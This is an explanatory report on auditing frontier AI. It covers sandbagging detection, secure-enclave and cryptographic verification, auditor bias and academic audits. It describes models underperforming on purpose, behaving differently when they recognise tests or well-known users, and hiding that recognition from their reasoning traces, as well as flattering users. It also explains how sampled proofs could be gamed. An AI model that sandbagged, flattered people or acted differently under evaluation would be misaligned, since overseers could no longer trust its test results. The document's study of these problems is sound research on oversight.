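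In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbagging and missing one of the two that were. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

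Training worked better than this score suggests. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The testers still struggled to identify them because some models that weren't sandbagging also improved. An auditor measuring what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, so fine-tuning would be enough for many safety questions.

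Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. The evidence is also limited because the tests had clear right answers and there was only one team of testers. Training the models on tasks where they were not sandbagging did not help, so an auditor needs at least one correct solution to the task in question. That is easy to get for a biology benchmark, but for a step in making a weapon, a university might have neither the solution nor permission to hold it.

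White-box testers can claim at most that the model stayed below the danger threshold after they trained it on the task and used the strongest attacks they knew. They cannot guarantee that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and they learn nothing about models the company did not show them.

### Documents, training data and staff

Many claims that matter to a regulator are about the company rather than a single model. Brundage and colleagues warn of audits that are correct about what they examined but misleading about the developer. For example, a company with a well-guarded flagship product may also have an internal version with fewer safeguards. It may loosen a filter after the audit, or protect its public interface well while leaving the weights easy to steal. Testing the flagship would not reveal these problems.

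Access to training data lets auditors trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful content and child abuse material in widely used public datasets. Outsiders can search a commercial model's training data in this way only if the company lets them. Charnock and colleagues describe levels of disclosure that range from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the datasets.

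Internal test results are also useful to an auditor. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. That was some evidence, but METR could not check it. Full transcripts would let an auditor see whether a low score came from a weak model or from a badly run test.

Such evidence also goes into the company's safety case, which the auditor can check step by step. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and because staff review the accounts that trigger it. The auditor would ask who wrote the test requests, whether the company had tuned the filter on them, and whether the tested filter is the one in service. The auditor would then pick some flagged accounts and find out what the staff did about them. Academics are used to examining how a test was done, but checking account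 reviews is more like financial auditing.

Documents are of little use to an auditor without people who can explain them. A file may not show why a launch went ahead despite an objection, for example, but an interviewer can ask. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, with some exaggeration, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none.

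With this kind of access, auditors can say whether the company followed its own procedures in the cases they sampled, but they cannot confirm that the records are complete. Accounting for computing power, as at AAL-3, would help them do so. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason.

Time limits what auditors can do at any level of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests, but not design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A few evaluators negotiated much more generous terms in 2026. Short deadlines are especially hard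 on academics who also teach, unless they prepare their tests well in advance.

### Structured access through an interface

Developers worry that deep access will lead to stolen weights. With structured access, the model stays on the company's servers, and the auditor works through an interface that permits only some operations. The auditor might use it to fine-tune the model on a set of examples, or to run a probe and get the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access" if the auditor can run any white-box analysis but cannot copy the weights.

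In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the test on a mock model and mock data that behave like the real ones but contain no secrets. The auditor then submits the code, and the company runs it on the real model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from the non-profit OpenMined that combines several privacy techniques for such projects. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out individual records from them.

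Developers already sell fine-tuning through an interface, but an interface flexible enough for a full white-box audit is harder to build. Casper and colleagues call its design an open research problem, partly because it is hard to predict which results would let someone reconstruct the model. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, while certain products of weights and activations could reveal the rest. The researchers suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. The alternative is to work on site, which gives auditors more freedom but costs more.

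### Secure enclaves and double-blind tests

Structured access protects the developer's secrets but exposes the auditor's test questions, which are all sent to the developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need protection. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of them. Developers can promise not to log an auditor's prompts, but the auditor can't verify that they keep the promise.

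A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, a step called attestation. A double-blind test uses an enclave as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave. Both parties obtain the signed fingerprint and check that it matches the software they agreed on.
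2. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the tests, both encrypted. Each may black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
3. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
4. The enclave runs the tests, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

In 2024, OpenMined ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK's state institute, using the public model GPT-2 and a test set of five rows. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the process took 28 minutes with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time went to reaching agreement.

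In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* announced the first test with real secrets on both sides, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, the non-profit where Brundage works, tested the model on prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model, and Singapore's state institute tested it on its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. No university was among the partners. The technical report gives no scores, so it provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

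The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against its users, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that some of Google's proprietary code was too difficult to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement. Rival governments would probably insist on a cloud that neither side controls. Even then, a Chinese auditor would have to trust Intel and Nvidia, the American companies that designed the chips.

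Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, rather than computing. They cite an Nvidia estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. The largest models will need many linked enclaves, which the pilot did not test. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

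*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, all at the University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a protocol for showing that customers get the model the auditor tested, which a double-blind test does not show. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the tests to the score. When a customer connects, a new enclave loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the record, and stops if they differ.

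Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used older technology, and running a compressed model with eight billion parameters inside its enclave on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor, which could also run the uncompressed model. Compression probably explains much of the drop in accuracy on one benchmark, from 58.9% to 51.4%. They expect that a version on suitable graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

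### Proofs that the tested model is the deployed one

Auditors can use cryptographic proofs to check which model a company is running without relying on a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Outsiders cannot work out the weights from the code, and if the company changes the weights, the code no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a particular answer came from the committed model without revealing the weights.

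*NanoZK*, by University of Southern California researcher Wang (2026), describes a procedure in which the auditor sends an input and receives the answer with a proof for each layer of the model. The auditor's software accepts the answer only if every proof is valid, the layers fit together, and the weights match the published commitment. If an auditor has already tested the model behind that commitment, anyone who runs this check later can confirm that the provider is still using it. However, the provider can read the auditor's input, so the method does not keep test questions secret.

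Such proofs take far longer than the computation they check. *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values in a run and then reveal only those along one path through the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the run into pieces and proves a random selection. The times below come from different computers and models, so they indicate only rough orders of magnitude.

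| Method | Model | Time for the provider | Time to check | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (zkLLM, 2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | One complete run |
| Proof for each layer | GPT-2-Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes (projected) | Not projected | One complete run |
| One path revealed | Compared with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 12 milliseconds | Values along the path |
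| Random pieces | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds | 5 of 163 pieces |

Checking only a random sample of pieces makes it practical to audit larger models, but it catches less cheating. Lim and Yong always check the first and last pieces and choose three of the other 161 at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, a single audit has a 1.9% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance would take 160 independent audits. Sampling might therefore deter a company that cheats on every answer, but not one that cheats only once.

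The provider must also be unable to predict which pieces the audit will check. Otherwise it could forge a run, see whether the forged pieces would be checked, and try again until they wouldn't be. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, someone else must supply a random number after the provider has committed to its values. A university could do this well, since it would need no access to the weights.

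The proof also concerns a simplified version of the model that uses less precise arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, the simplified version and the original ranked the same next token first about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore does not establish what customers are getting unless the company serves them the simplified version.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), by researchers at Peking University, Singapore Management University and a subsidiary of China Telecom, instead uses proofs to show how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor has chosen. The developer commits to the model before the test, so it cannot adjust that model to suit the text. The auditor sees neither the weights nor the training data, and the computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered.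 However, the developer needs the auditor's text to calculate the score, so the auditor would need new text for the next model.

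## Experiments on auditors and on models that notice who is testing them

A cryptographic proof can show that a score came from a particular model, but it cannot stop an auditor from misreporting a log or stop a model from behaving better in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, although most of those on auditors were in other industries. The best of these involved factories in western India.

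### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

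Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 plants, chosen at random, had a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
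2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

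Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

| Comparison of audits with back-checks | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average audit reading | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |
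| Particle readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Honest readings would have been as spread out as the back-check readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings show that some auditors were still falsifying their results.

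The improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. Comparing these firms' readings with back-checks gives a less certain result in the same direction (p = 0.12).

The reform also seems to have reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of this estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had histories of violations. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, and nearly all the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.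 They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment supports the package as a whole, but it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed, because every treatment plant got all three. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before the accuracy bonus existed, so these three parts together probably had some effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is weaker evidence, because all the treatment auditors got the bonus at the same time and the estimate depends on assumptions about trends. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts need each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors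 could still win work by being known as lenient if assignment were not random. In the incentive model described earlier, the reform both reduced d and raised q.

The engineering colleges' part in the experiment suggests that universities could contribute to AI governance by re-measuring a sample of other auditors' work. But nobody checked the colleges, and the experiment did not cover the audits that colleges of this kind did for Gujarat's most polluting plants, which hired and paid them in the usual way. It therefore provides no evidence that academic auditors are more honest than private ones. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

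### Bias in auditors who try to be impartial

Auditors can favour a client deliberately, by inventing readings, or without realising it. Back-checks help less when the evidence allows more than one honest interpretation.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 professional auditors from a Big Four firm. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, but the cases were hypothetical, nobody stood to gain, and the auditors could see from the title on the consent form that the study was about bias. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

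Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with members of the public, 56 of whom acted as advisers in each. An adviser first helped either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its value. Advisers earned extra money if this estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. In one experiment, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' value.

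Advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly according to whether they earned a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business. In the other experiment, every adviser earned a flat fee, and the bias was similar whether or not the adviser had got to know the client. With fewer than 20 advisers in each condition, these comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. The results still suggest that a flat fee will not make auditors impartial if they think of the developer as their client. However, the experiments may exaggerate the problem for auditors, because the advisers had already argued for one side.

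Experienced professionals can show the same bias when they score real files. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on standard risk scales. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap between the groups reached 0.85 standard deviations. Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they are objective.

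Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises later research suggesting that experts may side with whoever hired them mainly when the evidence has flaws to argue about. If so, AI audits could be prone to the same bias, because auditors often have to interpret incomplete or ambiguous test results.

*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reports a contrary result. In its laboratory game, the bias disappeared when auditors belonged to groups that socially pressured them to follow the group's goals. The author uses this to challenge an earlier claim that psychology makes independent auditing impossible. A university department could exert similar pressure, but it would help only if the auditor's colleagues valued an accurate report more than the next grant.

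### Whether disclosing a conflict helps

Academics usually deal with conflicts of interest by declaring them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can make advice worse. In experiments of this type, advisers help other people guess an amount, such as the value of a jar of coins, and earn more if the guess is too high. Advisers who have disclosed this may exaggerate more, because they feel they have given fair warning and expect the other person to discount what they say. The people they advise generally do not discount it enough.

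Schmidt and Koch replicated this result in a laboratory experiment on auditors' reports, but found that it reversed with experience, with disclosure eventually reducing bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the reversal depended on unrealistic feedback. Advisers in that experiment knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. The people they advised often learned this before the next round and could tell that the adviser had lied. Cain and Banker make a similar objection to an experiment by Church and Kuang, in which an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Cain is not a neutral critic, because he co-wrote the original study, but the objection fits the designs.

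Other experiments suggest that disclosure's effect depends on the setting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could raise or lower bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. This would not carry over to an auditor hired by the developer. The advisers' clients wanted accurate estimates, but Gujarat's plants wanted favourable reports, so competition among their auditors rewarded leniency.

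Academic auditors should declare company grants, because regulators can use the information when choosing auditors. But declaring a grant does little to correct an auditor's judgement unless someone can later catch a false or slanted report.

### How the user's identity changes a model's answers

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

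In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues on one form of this problem. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code put the user's e-mail address into the text the model reads, and some users are famous enough for the model to recognise. The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented ordinary Americans. In these tasks, the model chose an action in a dilemma and rated its confidence that it would really act that way, estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. It answered about 100 items per task for each identity.

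The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own conduct than with ordinary users, and it put its chance of solving a problem 1.5 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The rate of outright refusals hardly changed. Invented people at the same organisations, which included universities, produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an e-mail address from a known institution may have some effect even if the model has no information about the user.

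Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

Of 24 models from six families, including models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, 22 showed lower confidence with Askell's name than with control identities, and the difference was significant in 16. A repeat of the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, again found that well-known AI people affected confidence and grading, but Askell ranked only 45th among the identities, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first. An auditor would therefore struggle to predict which names will affect a new model.

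The effect is harder to see in some newer models because their written reasoning seldom refers to the user's identity. Such references appeared in 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces and 64% of GLM-4.6's, but in less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The shifts in behaviour showed no consistent trend from older to newer versions, so an auditor who relied on the traces could wrongly conclude that the problem was disappearing.

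The experiment probably overstates how much identity matters across all tasks. Zhong and colleagues chose the tasks after a pilot and did not scale up several that had shown no effect, including one on recognising cheating in transcripts. The tasks that showed no effect tended to have clearer right answers. Detailed marking instructions closed the gap in grades in three of the four versions they tried. A university laboratory could check for the effect by running part of its test twice, once from its own account and once from an account with an ordinary name.

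### How well models recognise tests

A model may also recognise a test from the task itself, whoever the user is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The paper's co-authors include staff of the UK's state institute.

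An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) gave scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues found that changing the wording of the question could move a score by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model had written the answers in the real conversations, since all the judges found Claude's more natural than other models'.

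These scores show what a model can work out when asked, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe can detect a difference in a model's activations that does not affect the model's answers.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's state institute showing that a model's spontaneous remarks can be a misleading measure of whether it recognizes tests. When testers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. A developer that published only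 the second measure would seem to have reduced test awareness when it had probably grown.

White-box access might reveal what the traces leave out, but the available tools are not yet good enough. Donnelly and colleagues, who work at academic institutes in Tübingen, trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations before it appeared, but none of the three families of interpretability tools they used did so reliably. The symbol appeared on nearly all the questions in one standard knowledge exam but on only 5% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts, so this model mostly recognised the format of exam questions. The tools' failure is still discouraging, because such obvious cues should have made prediction easier.

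It is less clear how much recognition changes what models do. In the research that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often some models took covert actions, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic accepts that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and gives this as one reason for caution in applying audit findings to real-world use. Auditors could help readers by publishing, alongside the test scores, an estimate of how often the model recognised the tests.

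### Chiodo and Steinhardt on sampling real use

One response is to observe models in ordinary use. In Krywko's article, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and must find a way to sample a model when it does not expect to be observed. This would work like an unannounced back-check. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce is not convinced that having people review random interactions is the answer, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

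Steinhardt's objection is strongest before a release, when there is no public use to sample. Random sampling, like test prompts, can also miss rare behaviour. If a model would misbehave only when it controlled a power station, for example, no sample would reveal this until someone gave it that control. Auditors have to construct such situations in advance and risk the model recognising them as tests.

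Chiodo's proposal is more useful for checking whether test results hold up after release. If a model refuses 99% of one kind of request in tests but only 90% in ordinary conversations, the auditor learns that the tests were unrepresentative or that the model treated them differently. The auditor can also use real conversations to write more natural tests. However, the developer holds the logs, so the auditor would need to draw the sample independently, and would also need to protect users' privacy.

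### From factories and laboratories to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had numerical limits and standard ways of measuring each pollutant, so a college could repeat a reading and compare the two numbers. Auditors can similarly repeat a black-box test and compare results if the developer keeps the same model version available. They cannot repeat an interview about safety culture in the same way, or pay the interviewer based on how accurate the answers were.

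Random assignment would also be harder for AI because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit audits of AI companies, but they would also give auditors more time to start sympathising with the company. Money raised for the study funded the Gujarat pool, so the experiment did not test a pool funded by the audited companies, which some people propose for AI.

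Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off power or water to about one in ten of them at least once in the year before the experiment. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the reforms under study and had a place on the research team. An international body that audited AI companies would have no comparable power to penalize them unless governments gave it some. A similar reform might make the reports it receives more truthful without making any developer safer.

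The laboratory studies indicate the direction of auditors' bias more reliably than its size. Their participants had little at stake and worked on short, artificial tasks, whereas an AI auditor might spend months on one company and hope to be invited back. Researchers could measure the bias more directly by adapting the forensic experiment. They could give several teams of AI evaluators the same test logs, tell some that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator had, and compare their verdicts.

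## Academic audits of AI systems in public use

The back-checkers in Gujarat could enter factories because the regulator supported the experiment. Academics who audit AI products mostly lack such backing and work with what any customer can see. They have still found serious faults, using a method that social scientists first applied to landlords and employers.

### From matched testers to algorithms

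In an audit study, researchers recruit testers who differ in a trait that should not matter, such as race, but are otherwise alike in every relevant way. The testers then apply for the same flats, jobs or loans. If letting agents keep telling the Black testers that a flat has gone and then show it to the white ones, race is the most likely explanation.

Written applications gave researchers tighter control. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Critics point out that a name may also suggest a social class, and that the method misses jobs people find through acquaintances. The method also takes up employers' time without their consent.

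Software is in some ways easier to audit than hiring by employers. A researcher can send it a thousand inputs that differ in a single detail, whereas two people posing as job applicants may also differ in unintended ways, such as charm. But many online services forbid fake accounts and automated queries, while employers never required applicants to agree not to test them.

### Gender Shades and Actionable Auditing

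In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries and graded skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use. Overall accuracy was about 88% to 94%, but error rates were very high for darker-skinned women.

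*Gender Shades* named the companies it audited. Raji and Buolamwini repeated its test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
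| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the named companies had in the first audit. Bad publicity probably explains some of the difference. It is hard to say how much, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in the first audit and the researchers did not choose the named companies at random. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement may be specific to official portraits.

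Gebru worked for Microsoft Research at the time, which would be a clear conflict of interest for an auditor of Microsoft. The tie matters less here because other researchers could rerun the test.

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended sales of its product to the police for a year. Both decisions came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

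### Job advertisements on Facebook

Advertising systems are harder to audit because outsiders cannot see which advertisements other people are shown. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) got around this by buying job advertisements on Facebook, giving each the same target audience, and reading the reports that Facebook provides to advertisers. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for timber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

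Users' own clicks could have caused the skewed delivery, since the system learns from them. The researchers therefore made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed in much the same way, so Facebook's automatic analysis of the pictures must have played a part.

Men and women might also have differed in their qualifications for these jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for this by pairing advertisements for jobs with similar requirements, such as driving for two delivery companies, one with mostly male drivers and one with more women. Facebook's ad delivery reproduced the existing gender imbalance, but they found no such effect on LinkedIn.

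### Chatbots and the people who use them

Anyone can send prompts to a chatbot, so university audits of chatbots have multiplied. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, tested 11 models for flattery. They gave the models descriptions of things users had done and compared their answers with people's answers. The models endorsed the user's behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

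Cheng and colleagues then ran two pre-registered experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better, which suggests that training models on user ratings may make the problem worse.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. An audit that tested only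 the models would have greatly overestimated their usefulness to patients.

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these two studies, so the percentages don't apply to today's products. The Oxford design is still worth copying, because even with better models, patients may not describe the right symptoms or follow the advice.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Academics can also audit a company's public statements. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power they used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle.

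The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Part of the drop may be due to changes in method, because the team rewrote the indicators and added new companies. However, scores also fell at companies that appeared in both editions, by 29 points at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Some companies had become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, which makes published benchmark scores hard to trust.

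The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company can score well by fully describing a poor practice. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index did considerably better. The team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The edition took a year, even with AI agents helping with the searching.

The index also shows how conflicts of interest can arise in academic audits. Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalised the scores by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Many audits disclose less than this, but the disclosure does not fully answer Bak-Coleman's objection about pending job offers, because people usually negotiate a job before they start it.

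### How companies have kept researchers out

A company can most easily stop an outside audit by closing the interface that researchers use. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). An interface can also stay open but be of little use. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, complain of X's high fees and of gaps and bugs in TikTok's research interface.

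Companies can also ban people who study their systems. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The same summer, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended a similar study of Instagram, saying that Facebook had threatened it with formal action. The AI company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

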